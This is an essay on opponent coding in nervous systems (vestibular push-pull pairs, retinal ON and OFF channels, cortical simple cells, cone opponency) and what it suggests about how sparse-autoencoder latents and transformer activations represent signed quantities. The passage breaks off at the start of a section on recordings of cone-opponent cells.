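# What biological opponent coding suggests about how networks represent signed quantities

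## How units that cannot go negative can carry a signed quantity

Opponent coding represents a signed quantity by giving each direction its own channel. A signed quantity is any variable that can lie on either side of a reference value, such as light above or below the local average, a surface redder or greener than its surroundings, or a pressure too high or too low. Nervous systems code many such variables in opposed pairs, partly because neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and cannot fire fewer than zero of them. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that also cannot be negative. Some of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Such a pair might be one signed axis that the autoencoder has split in two, or it might be two separate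 things. Neuroscientists have studied the biological version of this question for decades, so their work may offer guidance.

A head can turn left or right at different speeds, so its rotational velocity is a signed quantity that is zero when the head is still. The semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops in each inner ear, sense the rotation, and nerve fibers carry the signal to the brainstem. Suppose a fiber fired only in proportion to leftward velocity. A left turn of 3 units would produce 3 units of firing, and a still head would produce none. A right turn of 2 units would require a firing rate of −2, which is impossible. The fiber would stay silent, so downstream neurons would receive the same signal for a right turn as for no turn.

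Engineers call this kind of cut-off rectification: a rectifier passes values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. With the threshold at zero, the function is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), short for "rectified linear unit". One rectified unit loses half of a signed variable. Two of them with opposite preferences lose nothing, because for any value s

s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

A value of +3 becomes 3 in one unit and 0 in the other, and 3 − 0 gives back +3. A value of −2 becomes 0 and 2, and 0 − 2 gives back −2. This requires a second unit and a later stage that subtracts the second unit's value from the first's.

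### Four codes and their costs

Splitting is only one solution, and canal fibers use another. They fire steadily even when the head is still, at about 100 spikes per second in macaques, according to Wiboonsaksakul, Leavitt Brown and Cullen (2024) in *Restoring vestibular function during natural self-motion*. Rotation one way speeds the fiber up and rotation the other way slows it down, so a single unit carries both signs. The resting rate limits the range, since a fiber that rests at 100 spikes per second can drop by at most 100. Natural head movements do push fibers to that floor, and to a ceiling in the other direction, so the response follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The resting rate also uses energy when there is no rotation to signal. *Neural substrates, dynamics and thresholds of galvanic vestibular stimulation* reports recordings from 119 canal fibers, with mean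 resting rates of 111.2 spikes per second for regularly firing fibers and 96.3 for irregular ones.

The vestibular system also uses a second unit, pairing each canal with one on the other side of the head whose sensory cells face the opposite way (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001, *The Semicircular Canals*). When the head turns left, firing rises above baseline in the left vestibular nerve and falls below it in the right. A right turn does the reverse. In this push-pull pair, subtracting one firing rate from the other removes the baseline, so the later stage needs no separate record of the resting rate.

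Balance implants lack that second side because surgeons usually implant only one ear. The device has to signal both directions through one nerve, by raising and lowering its pulse rate around a baseline of roughly 100 to 150 pulses per second. According to Wiboonsaksakul and colleagues, switching the baseline on creates an imbalance at first, and patients need about 30 minutes to adapt before the device can add the motion signal. They have to adapt because, in a push-pull system, extra firing on one side alone looks the same as a turn.

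In a rectified opponent pair, both units are silent at the reference value and only one is active at a time. Retinal ON and OFF cells, which respond to increases and decreases of light, come closest to this arrangement. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) describes the usual energy argument for it: each neuron fires less because it has to cover only part of the range. According to *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast* (Yedutenko, Howlett and Kamermans, 2021), the split doubles the number of transmission lines and halves the information on each. Because busier lines use more energy per bit, this cuts the total metabolic load by about half. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result for neurons with random (Poisson) spiking and a fixed budget of spikes, in which the split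 at most doubles the Fisher information per spike, a measure of how precisely the signal can be estimated from the responses. The full doubling requires a signal that is symmetric around zero, and the gain disappears for a signal that never goes negative.

A tuned code gives each unit its own preferred value instead of assigning units to opposite directions. A neuron's tuning curve is its average response to each value of a stimulus, and it peaks at the preferred value. One unit can prefer −2 and another +3, so the sign needs no special treatment. Covering a wider range or achieving a finer resolution takes more units. To recover the value, a later stage has to combine the responses of the whole population, for instance by averaging the preferred values with the firing rates as weights, rather than doing a single subtraction.

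We can compare the resources each code needs in a toy case where s takes each whole-number value from −3 to +3 equally often. We scale each code so that a simple readout recovers s. For the tuned code, we assume the extreme version, in which only the best-matching unit fires, at a rate of 3.

| Code | Units | Rates at +3 | Rates at −2 | Rates at 0 | Highest rate needed | Average total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
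| One unit around a baseline | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Push-pull pair | 2 | 3 and 0 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rectified opponent pair | 2 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Tuned code | 7 | 3 in the "+3" unit | 3 in the "−2" unit | 3 in the "0" unit | 3 | 3 |

The rectified pair uses the least activity here, and its advantage grows when large values are rare. If s were 0 nine times out of ten and ±3 otherwise, the pair's activity would average 0.3. The single unit's activity would still average 3, because its baseline depends on the most extreme value, however rare that value is.

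### What subtraction does to shared noise

The table leaves out noise, and noise favors the push-pull pair. Neurons do not respond identically to the same stimulus twice, and some of the fluctuation is common to many neurons at once. Write b for the baseline, g for the sensitivity of each unit, c for the shared fluctuation, and e₁ and e₂ for the private ones. The two units of a push-pull pair then respond with

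r₁ = b + gs + c + e₁
r₂ = b − gs + c + e₂

and their difference is

r₁ − r₂ = 2gs + e₁ − e₂.

Subtracting one unit's response from the other's doubles the signal and cancels the baseline and the shared fluctuation. If the noise in each unit has variance σ² and the correlation between the two units' noise is ρ, the difference has noise variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The ratio of signal power to noise power is therefore 2/(1 − ρ) times that of one unit, which is a factor of 2 when the noise is independent and 4 when ρ = 0.5.

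Averbeck, Latham and Pouget make the same point geometrically in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (2006). When one neuron's response is plotted against the other's, each stimulus produces a cloud of points, and shared noise stretches every cloud along the rising diagonal. If the two neurons have similar tuning, the centers of the clouds also lie along that diagonal, so the clouds overlap. Opposite tuning places the centers along the falling diagonal, which keeps the clouds apart.

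It is less clear how much this matters in a real brain. Averbeck and colleagues report that noise correlations only slightly increased or decreased the information in recorded pairs of neurons from several cortical areas of rats and monkeys. But small effects in pairs can become larger in populations. In a model where similarly tuned neurons shared the most noise, correlations of at most 0.1 changed the information in a pair by less than 1% but reduced the information in a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25.

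*Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* provides more direct evidence for subtraction. It describes recorded pairs of neurons, one in visual area V1 and one in area V4, with opposite preferences for binocular disparity (the small offset between the two eyes' images that indicates depth) and positively correlated noise. A model neuron that subtracted a weighted V1 spike count from the V4 count reduced the shared noise, but the study did not observe this subtraction in real neurons.

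Subtracting one unit's output from the other's removes less shared noise in a fully rectified pair than in a push-pull pair, because the silent unit usually carries no copy of the noise. Suppose the signed quantity s is +3 and a shared fluctuation of +1 arrives before rectification. The rectified units output ReLU(3 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−3 + 1) = 0, so their difference is 4 and the full error remains. A push-pull pair with a baseline of 5 and a sensitivity of 1 would output 9 and 3, and half the difference is exactly 3. The rectified pair does somewhat better if the fluctuation arrives after the rectifier. A fluctuation of +1 raises the outputs to 4 and 1 and cancels in the difference. A fluctuation of −1 lowers the active unit to 2 but cannot lower the silent one below 0, so the difference is 2 instead of 3.

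Real circuits can fall between these extremes. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of the retina's amacrine cells, describes inhibition that crosses from one pathway to the other. This inhibition partly undoes rectification, so a cell excited by darkening is also inhibited by brightening.

### From firing rates to the residual stream

Unlike the firing rates of neurons, some of the values inside a language model can be negative. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. In Pythia-1B, a small open model common in this research, the vector has 2,048 entries, each of which can be positive or negative.

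Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write the assumption as

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_P h_P + remainder,

where x is the residual stream vector, each h is the direction of one concept, and each α measures how much of that concept is present. For any one token most of the α values are zero. The others can have either sign, and the sign can carry meaning: in a sentence about a monarch, the sign along a gender direction separates "king" from "queen". A model can also store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The entries of x are then a poor guide to the concepts.

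The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of f(x) is one latent. A latent's encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when it fires. When it fires, it adds its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most latents at zero for any token. There are far more latents than dimensions in x.

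The function σ is where the sign goes missing. Three versions are common, and each acts on the encoder's raw output u:

- ReLU outputs max(u, 0).
- JumpReLU outputs u if u reaches a threshold θ, which is not negative, and 0 otherwise.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its original form also applies a ReLU, though this rarely matters: with thousands of latents and a small k, the k largest entries are nearly always positive already.

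All three therefore give zero or a positive number. Sparsity does not require this. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that coefficients could take either sign in classical sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs. Zhu and colleagues derive each of the three functions as a single step of a standard sparse coding algorithm. The restriction comes from a term in the objective that puts an infinite penalty on any negative coefficient. Without that term, the same derivation gives latents that can go negative.

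An SAE encoding a signed variable faces much the same constraint as the nerve fiber. Suppose the residual stream contains 3d for one token and −2d for another, where d is a direction that runs from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". A latent with decoder direction d can output 3 for the first token, but it cannot output −2 for the second. Another latent with decoder direction −d can represent the second token by outputting 2, since 2 × (−d) = −2d. The two latents form a rectified opponent pair, and the first latent's activation minus the other's gives the signed value. A threshold adds a dead zone around zero. With JumpReLU and θ = 1, both latents output zero for values of +0.4 and −0.4.

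A standard SAE could use the baseline code to represent such an axis with one latent, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that it needs two opposed latents is slightly too strong. The latent could output s + 3 while the decoder bias contributes −3d, and the sum would equal sd for every s down to −3. Dorrell and colleagues include a similar constant in the readout of their model neurons. In an SAE, however, this latent would be active on almost every token, including those where s is zero, and each time it would add to the sparsity penalty or take up one of the k places. If s is zero on most tokens, splitting it across two latents therefore adds much less to the penalty or takes up far fewer places. If s is rarely zero, TopK favors neither code much, and we would have to look at trained SAEs to find out which one they learn.

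A language model's residual stream can hold negative values, so it can carry a signed quantity along a single direction d. It can contain −2d as easily as 3d, and a later layer can read the signed value with a single weighted sum. In biological neurons, Dorrell and colleagues show that the floor at zero can also tie an efficient code to particular neurons, since rotating the population's activity would push some rates below zero. Without a floor, a rotated set of axes can work equally well. A recording from one neuron can therefore reveal one half of a real opponent pair, while two opposite SAE latents may reflect only the SAE's own non-negativity constraint.

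Transformers do rectify in one place, the hidden neurons of their MLP blocks. An MLP block reads the residual stream, computes a few thousand hidden values, passes them through a nonlinear function and adds a weighted sum of the results back to the stream. In older designs the function is ReLU, so the neurons' outputs, like firing rates, cannot go below zero. Carrying a signed value through such a layer unchanged takes two neurons, by the same identity as before. GPT-2 and Pythia use a smooth variant, GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its output dips to a minimum of about −0.17 and returns toward zero for strongly negative inputs, so GELU neurons are nearly rectified. The identity still holds exactly, since GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. Many newer models, including Gemma 2, use gated neurons, which multiply one such nearly rectified value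 by a second, unrestricted one. The second value can have either sign, so a single gated neuron can output a large negative or a large positive number.

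## Recordings from nervous systems: ON and OFF channels and push-pull circuits

The retina builds its opponent pair from a single signal that can rise or fall. Photoreceptors, the cells at the back of the eye that absorb light, do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises in the dark and falls in the light, and they constantly release the chemical glutamate onto the next cells, more in the dark and less in the light. One photoreceptor can therefore represent both signs, as increases and decreases from a resting level, much as a canal fiber does.

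The ON and OFF channels split at the next synapse, where photoreceptors connect to bipolar cells. Ichinose and Habib (2022), in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*, trace the two signs to two kinds of glutamate receptor. OFF bipolar cells have ionotropic receptors, which are ion channels that glutamate opens. Photoreceptors release more glutamate when the light dims, and this excites the OFF cells. ON bipolar cells have a receptor called mGluR6. When glutamate binds to it, a chain of molecules inside the cell closes a separate channel, TRPM1, which inhibits the cell. Light reduces the glutamate, so TRPM1 opens and the cell becomes active. A cone (a daylight photoreceptor) sends the same glutamate signal to both kinds of cell, so the receptor alone determines the sign of the response.

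Bipolar cells connect to ganglion cells, which fire spikes and whose axons form the optic nerve. ON and OFF bipolar cells make these connections at different depths of the retina, so the two channels stay separate. Some ganglion cells branch at both depths and respond to both increases and decreases in light.

Physiologists knew about the ganglion cells long before anyone knew about the receptors. In 1938 Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibers of the optic nerve, mostly in frogs, and found that some fired when a light came on, some when it went off and some at both moments. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler showed that a ganglion cell responds in opposite ways to light in a small central region and light in the ring around it. Hartline had thought ON and OFF cells marked the start and end of a stimulus. That view changed when experimenters began showing spots on a screen that was already lit,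 according to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare. An ON cell fires when a spot brighter than the background appears, and an OFF cell fires when a darker one does. The signed quantity is local contrast, and its reference value is the brightness of the surroundings.

ON and OFF ganglion cells, however, form two opposing populations, and no particular OFF cell is the partner of a particular ON cell. When anatomists stained whole retinas and focused the microscope on one depth at a time, they saw that the ON cells formed a regular array with little overlap. The OFF cells also formed a regular array, but the positions of the two arrays had no obvious relation to each other. An antipodal pair in a sparse autoencoder has exactly two members, so the comparison with the retina is looser than it first appears.

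The channels remain separate in the lateral geniculate nucleus, or LGN, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. They converge in the primary visual cortex, V1. Simple cells there respond to brightening in one elongated strip of the visual field and to darkening in the strip beside it. In complex cells the two regions overlap, so a bright edge and a dark edge at the same place can both make the cell fire. A cell that adds its ON and OFF inputs, instead of subtracting one from the other, computes

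ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|,

which is the size of the contrast without its sign. Keeping the channels apart lets later cells obtain either s or |s| with a single weighted sum. From a signed value alone, |s| would require another nonlinear step.

### Vision without the ON channel

Recordings show which stimuli make a cell fire, but not whether the animal's vision depends on that cell. Researchers could test this with a drug called APB (2-amino-4-phosphonobutyric acid). APB is similar enough to glutamate to activate mGluR6, so it keeps ON bipolar cells in their darkness state regardless of the light, while OFF bipolar cells continue to work. *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* recounts how researchers first demonstrated the effect with recordings from inside the cells of the mudpuppy, a large salamander.

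In *Central connections of the retinal ON and OFF pathways*, Schiller (1982) infused APB into the eyes of rhesus monkeys and recorded from cells in the LGN and V1. ON cells in the LGN stopped responding, and OFF cells changed little. V1 cells stopped responding to the light edge of a moving bar, and some began responding to the dark edge. But they still responded selectively to the bar's orientation and direction of motion, which is evidence against the idea that the brain needs both the ON and OFF channels to compute those properties.

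Peter Schiller, Julie Sandell and John Maunsell then tested what monkeys could see without the ON channel, and published the results in 1986. A monkey fixed its gaze on a point until a spot brighter or darker than the background appeared elsewhere on the screen. If it looked at the spot, it received a drop of apple juice. In the data from the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the monkey normally found more than 90% of the bright spots and took about 250 milliseconds to look at them. With APB in the eye, it found bright spots only slightly more often than chance, and the average delay rose to 406 milliseconds. It still found about 95% of the dark spots, as quickly as before. The 1986 paper also reported a marked loss of contrast sensitivity, but only mild impairments in the perception of shape, color, flicker, movement and depth.

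OFF ganglion cells usually fire at some rate even when nothing changes, and a bright spot can lower that rate, so an observer with access to every OFF cell might detect brightening from these drops in firing. Recordings cannot settle whether the monkey's brain does this, but the APB experiment shows that the drops were not enough for this task. It does not show that they carry no information, because the monkey's brain had developed with both channels working and had little time to adapt to losing one. The block also does not leave the OFF channel fully intact. In the guinea pig retina, the ON pathway inhibits OFF ganglion cells even under steady light, so silencing the ON pathway removes some of that inhibition.

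A dark-adapted monkey with APB in its eye, however, missed both bright and dark spots, and on the few trials it got right, its delays more than tripled. Rods, the photoreceptors for night vision, connect mainly to a single type of bipolar cell, which uses mGluR6, so APB blocks the whole rod signal before it splits into ON and OFF pathways. The signal splits one step later, at the AII amacrine cell, which passes it unchanged to the ON pathway through a direct electrical connection and inverts it for the OFF pathway through an inhibitory synapse. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* describes this as the route that both channels share near the limit of vision. The retina therefore produces the same opponent pair with two different circuits, and the same intervention removes one sign in daylight and both at night.

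APB blocks only one of the two channels, but in fruit flies researchers can test each channel by switching off chosen neurons genetically. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* reviews experiments by Joesch and colleagues on L1 and L2, two types of neuron that receive input from the fly's photoreceptors. Blocking the output of L1 reduced the responses of motion-sensitive neurons to brightening, and blocking L2 reduced their responses to dimming. Clark and colleagues later confirmed the result in the behavior of walking flies. The separation is incomplete, because at least two more types, L3 and L4, also contribute.

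### Push-pull in cortical simple cells

Simple cells in V1 carry out the subtraction that recovers a signed value from two rectified channels. Take one point in the region where brightening excites the cell, and let s be the contrast there. ON cells in the LGN excite the simple cell directly. OFF cells with the same location excite an inhibitory neuron, which in turn inhibits the simple cell. In an idealized version, the net input is

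V = w_E ReLU(s) − w_I ReLU(−s),

where w_E and w_I are the strengths of excitation and inhibition. If both equal 1, then V = s. Real LGN cells also fire at rest, so darkening withdraws some of the ON cells' excitation at the same time as it adds inhibition. The simple cell's own spikes are rectified again, because it fires only when V exceeds a threshold. The signed value exists inside the cell, as a voltage that can move either way, and the output is once more one half of a pair.

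An electrode recording spikes from outside the cell cannot detect this arrangement when a dark spot is the only input. A spot with a contrast of −2 would leave V at 0 if the cell received only ON excitation, whereas push-pull lowers V to −2, and the cell is silent in both cases. The difference appears only when another input excites the cell at the same time. An added input of 2 would raise V to 2 with ON excitation alone, but with push-pull it only brings V back to 0.

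Intracellular electrodes, which measure the voltage or current of a single cell from within, can distinguish the two cases. *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* summarizes such experiments by Hirsch, Martinez and colleagues. In most simple cells, a light square flashed on the ON region excited the cell, and a dark square in the same place inhibited it. A small fraction of cells behaved differently. In "push-null" cells the opposite contrast had no effect, so V is closer to ReLU(s). In "push-push" cells both contrasts caused excitation, so V is closer to |s|.

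Most of this evidence comes from cats. The same principles probably apply in primates, according to *Temporal filtering of luminance and chromaticity in macaque visual cortex*, which describes two consequences of push-pull. It stops a strong stimulus of the wrong polarity from driving the cell. It also makes the cell less sensitive to very fast flicker, because excitation and inhibition that arrive almost together cancel, so the subtraction discards some of the signal that reaches the cortex.

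Schiller's recordings with APB fit this circuit reasonably well. If ON cells inhibit a simple cell in its OFF region, silencing them should strengthen its response to darkening there, and some cortical cells did start responding to dark edges under the drug. Orientation tuning also survived, which is harder to reconcile with descriptions in which the arrangement of ON and OFF strips determines a cell's preferred orientation. Possibly, each strip is itself elongated, so a cell that has lost its ON strip still has a long OFF strip at the same angle.

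Learning can also produce push-pull circuits that were not built into a model. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes a model whose simple cells receive separate ON and OFF inputs. After learning, the excitatory connections from ON cells and the inhibitory connections from OFF cells had similar patterns at nearly the same locations, though the match varied from cell to cell.

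### Opponent pairs in other systems

ON and OFF cells are common outside vision. *ON selectivity in the Drosophila visual system is a multisynaptic process* lists examples from smell, hearing, temperature sensing and electrolocation, in which fish sense objects through electric fields. *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles* adds chemical sensing more generally. The mechanisms and the relation between ON and OFF cells both vary a good deal across these systems.

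In the inner ear, the sign comes from the mechanics of the sensory cells. Each hair cell carries a bundle of stiff hairs of graded height. When fluid bends the bundle toward its tallest hair, ion channels open and excite the cell. Bending the other way closes channels that were partly open at rest, so the nerve fiber fires below its baseline rate. Brainstem neurons on each side inhibit their counterparts across the midline, which strengthens the push-pull contrast between the left and right canals.

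After a period of recovery, a person with one working ear can usually keep their gaze steady during slow head turns in both directions, because the remaining nerve still signals both. The reflex fails during a quick turn toward the damaged side because the remaining nerve's firing rate drops to its minimum. Losing one of two nerves with baseline firing thus reduces the range in one direction, whereas blocking the ON channel with APB in daylight nearly abolished the detection of one sign.

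The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* senses salt with two neurons, ASEL on the left of its head and ASER on the right. In 2008 Hiroshi Suzuki and colleagues used calcium imaging to show that ASEL became active when the salt concentration rose and ASER became active when it fell. ASEL activity promotes forward movement and ASER activity promotes turning, so the worm keeps going when it is moving toward more salt and changes course when it is moving away. Each neuron senses salt directly, using different receptor proteins, whereas bipolar cells divide the signal from a shared input cell. ASEL is more sensitive to sodium, and ASER to chloride and potassium. For ordinary table salt, ASEL minus ASER gives the direction of change. If sodium rose while chloride fell, however, both neurons could become active, and subtracting one signal from the other would hide most of the change in each ion.

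In the mouse visual cortex, the signed quantity may be an error, the difference between how fast the scene moves past a running mouse and the speed its own movement predicts. The error is positive when the scene moves faster than predicted and negative when it moves slower. Excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the cortex rarely fire at rest, so a drop in firing could signal very little. Separate neurons for positive and negative errors would avoid this problem. Rebecca Jordan and Georg Keller tested this in 2020 by recording the voltage inside such neurons while mice ran through a virtual environment that sometimes stopped moving. Most of the neurons responded to the stop, some with a rise in voltage and others with a fall. Running and visual motion had opposite effects on the voltage, as expected if the neuron subtracts one from the other. A neuron for negative errors would receive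 excitation from running and inhibition from visual motion, and a neuron for positive errors would receive the reverse.

Sean O'Toole, Hassana Oyibo and Keller found in 2023 that the two groups also express different genes, so they appear to be distinct cell types. Whether they signal prediction error is still disputed. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued in 2021 that ordinary tuning to visual features can explain responses to a sudden stop without any prediction. If so, the two groups would still respond in opposite directions, but not to prediction error.

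### How far ON and OFF cells differ

The formula ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) assumes that both channels measure the same s in the same way. If one channel were only more sensitive than the other, a later stage could easily correct for this by multiplying its response by a constant before subtracting. ON pathways tend to be more sensitive to contrast than OFF pathways in recordings from cats, macaques and the human cortex. *Contrast Sensitivity of ON and OFF Human Retinal Pathways in Myopia* reports human retinal responses to light and dark flashes at ten contrasts, and the response curves closely matched those from the animal studies.

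A difference in size between ON and OFF cells is harder to correct, because the cells average the image over different areas and no constant factor converts one average into the other. Dacey and Petersen (1992), in *Dendritic field size and morphology of midget and parasol ganglion cells*, stained single cells in donated human retinas and compared neighboring ON and OFF cells, which they identified by depth. The branches of midget cells, which are small and support fine detail, spread 1.5 times as wide in ON cells as in OFF cells, on average over 14 pairs. For parasol cells, which are larger and respond better to faint or rapid changes, the ratio was 1.3 over 10 pairs. A ratio of 1.5 in width is 2.25 in area, so a dark spot that just covers an OFF midget cell's branches would cover 44% of its ON neighbor's.

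Because OFF cells are smaller, there should also be more of them. If both arrays cover the retina with equal overlap, the human ratios imply about 2.3 OFF midget cells for every ON midget cell and 1.7 OFF parasol cells for every ON one. *Dynamics of Contrast Decrement and Increment Responses in Human Visual Cortex* reports that OFF cells are more numerous and that dark contrasts are more common than light ones in natural scenes.

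Those human measurements came from anatomy, but Florentina Soto and colleagues later recorded directly from human ganglion cells, using retinas from patients who had undergone eye surgery. According to WashU Medicine's *Efficient information coding in the human retina*, ON cells responded best to larger stimuli than OFF cells did, in both midget and parasol types. The ON cells also responded more briefly, began to fire at lower thresholds and covered a wider range of stimulus strengths. Recordings from macaque parasol cells show a similar difference, with ON receptive fields about 20% wider than OFF ones.

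The macaque ON and OFF parasol cells also differ in linearity. ON cells are closer to the baseline code, since they lower their firing by graded amounts when the light dims and so carry some information about both signs. OFF cells are more strongly rectified, and their firing barely changes when the light brightens. Dimming therefore changes both responses, while brightening mainly changes the ON response, so ON minus OFF is steeper below zero than above it.

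This is not a fixed property of the two channels. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* found the reverse in marmosets, whose ON parasol cells were more nonlinear, though differences in light level or other conditions might explain some of this. In complete darkness, primate ON parasol cells fire less than once every two seconds and OFF parasol cells fire about 20 times per second, so the OFF cells have much more room to signal by slowing down. Much of the evidence for silent, rectified ganglion cells comes from retinas in a dish, but *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports generally high baseline firing in awake mice. The retina may therefore use a strictly rectified code less than textbook diagrams suggest.

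Even within one animal, the differences between ON and OFF cells vary by cell type. Ichinose and Habib describe recordings from three ON-OFF pairs of ganglion cell types in the rodent retina. In the brisk-sustained pair, the ON cells had larger receptive fields and briefer responses than the OFF cells. In the brisk-transient pair, the ON cells had smaller receptive fields and more sustained responses. The third pair, small transient cells, showed little difference. An adjustment that made one pair symmetrical would therefore make another pair less symmetrical.

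The channels also adapt differently to contrast. Many retinal cells respond faster when contrast rises, and Yedutenko and colleagues report that OFF cells speed up much more than ON cells in several species. In salamanders, OFF bipolar cells shortened the time over which they add up their input by 8%, while ON bipolar cells showed no change. That comparison may exaggerate the difference because the experimenters used rapid flicker, which photoreceptors partly smooth out. ON cells might have adapted too if the stimulus had been slower.

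A more basic problem, which mouse recordings suggest, is that the two channels can measure contrast on different scales. If one light dims from 100 units to 50 and another from 10 to 5, the relative change is 50% in both cases, but the absolute changes are 50 units and 5. From night-time light levels up to bright twilight, the response strength of mouse OFF ganglion cells follows the absolute change, while that of ON cells depends on a mixture of the absolute and the relative change. The ratio between the responses to an increase and a decrease of the same relative contrast therefore varies with the background light, and a signed axis would need a correction that depends on that light.

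### What subtraction would lose

For simple static pictures, the asymmetries appear to matter fairly little. Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from nearly complete arrays of ON and OFF parasol cells in 15 recordings from nine macaques. They showed the retinas thousands of photographs and fitted a weight from every cell to every pixel to reconstruct each image as a weighted sum of spike counts. The weights could be positive or negative, so OFF activity could represent darkness. The correlation between reconstructions and originals averaged 0.76, and two simple nonlinear methods improved on it only slightly. The reconstructions mostly lacked fine detail that parasol cells are too sparse to resolve. Reconstructions from ON cells or OFF cells alone missed part of the brightness range.

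This supports the view that the two populations carry opposite signs of brightness. It gives less support to replacing each ON-OFF pair with one number, because the reconstruction used separate weights for each cell. Brackbill and colleagues also found that ON and OFF cells conveyed largely independent, complementary information about the image.

Some of that information concerns more than brightness. *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity* reports that primate OFF parasol cells respond nonlinearly to spatial detail in natural images, while ON parasol cells respond almost linearly to the same images. As a made-up example, suppose an ON cell responds to the average contrast of a patch, while an OFF cell rectifies each half separately before averaging. A uniform patch with a contrast of +1 gives an ON response of 1 and an OFF response of 0. A patch with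 +3 in one half and −1 in the other has the same average, so the ON response is again 1, but the OFF response is 0.5. The two responses together distinguish these patches, but subtracting OFF from ON gives the patterned patch a value of 0.5, the same as a uniform patch with a contrast of +0.5.

In this example both units are active together, which cannot happen under the rectified identity if they encode a single signed variable. If two supposed opposites often fire together, and their joint activity correlates with another property of the input, then at least two quantities are present. Joint activity alone is weaker evidence, because two units with baseline activity will also both be active near the reference value.

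Subtraction can also hide which channel a later circuit uses. Ichinose and Habib contrast functions that combine ON and OFF signals with functions that depend on one pathway, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes on a moving scene and the fear response to an object looming toward the animal. A dark shape expanding overhead excites OFF cells. A retinal recording that kept only ON minus OFF could still show that the shape was dark, but not whether a later circuit uses OFF cells alone or the difference.

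## Color opponency in the visual system and in trained vision networks

The ON and OFF channels split a signal that every photoreceptor carries. For color, the visual system must first compare the responses of different receptors, because none of them alone signals redder or greener. Only then can separate cells represent redder and greener.

Most people have three types of cone, called S, M and L, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths, with peaks near 430, 530 and 560 nanometers. A cone responds the same way to every photon it absorbs, so a dim light near its peak can produce the same response as a bright light far from it. A single cone therefore cannot distinguish a change in color from a change in brightness.

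The signals from the three types of cone are strongly correlated. Each type responds to much of the visible spectrum, and the L and M peaks are only 30 nanometers apart, so almost any light that excites L cones also excites M cones. Changes in lighting add to the correlation, because a surface that moves from shade into sunlight sends more light to all three types of cone.

### Removing the correlation

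Suppose an L cone and an M cone view four equally common patches, and we write each response as a deviation from that cone's average.

| Patch | L | M | L + M | L − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, reddish | 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Bright, greenish | 9 | 11 | 20 | −2 |
| Dark, reddish | −9 | −11 | −20 | 2 |
| Dark, greenish | −11 | −9 | −20 | −2 |

The responses of the L and M cones have a correlation of 0.98, so the second cone adds little information to the first. Their sum gives brightness and their difference gives color. Both are signed quantities, and the correlation between them is zero. The covariance of L + M and L − M equals the variance of L minus the variance of M, so the sum and difference are uncorrelated when the two variances are equal. Otherwise, uncorrelated signals require unequal cone weights.

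Opponent coding helps when signals travel along noisy lines. Suppose each line can carry values from −11 to 11 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If one line carries the L cone signal and another carries the M cone signal, a later stage can subtract them, but the difference has noise of about 1.4 on a signal of only ±2. If the retina subtracts first, it can amplify the difference 5.5 times to fill the line. Once the later stage scales the difference back down, its noise is only about 0.2. The retina must shrink the sum to fit its line, which raises the sum's noise from 1.4 to 1.8, but this is still small relative to its signal of ±20.

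Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk applied this reasoning to all three cone types in 1983. From the cones' sensitivities to each wavelength, they derived one channel that adds the cone signals and two that take differences between them. Daniel Ruderman, Thomas Cronin and Chuan-Chin Chiao tested the idea on natural scenes in 1998, using images with a full spectrum recorded at every pixel. They calculated how the cones would respond, took logarithms, and found that the uncorrelated axes were close to a sum of all three signals, a comparison of S with L and M together, and a comparison of L with M.

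However, decorrelation does not fully determine the axes. If we scale the sum and the difference in the table to equal variance, any rotation of the two is also uncorrelated, including their own sum and difference. The argument also gives a single signed value, L − M, but does not determine whether one cell or two should carry it. Answering either question requires looking at what the cells do.

### Recordings of cone-opponent cells

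Wiesel and Hubel (1966) credit Russell De Valois and collaborators with finding the first color-opponent cells in the macaque LGN, in 1958. Some wavelengths excited these cells and others inhibited them. Gunnar Svaetichin had already recorded similar responses in the fish retina. In cats, which distinguish colors poorly, opponent cells were rare or absent.

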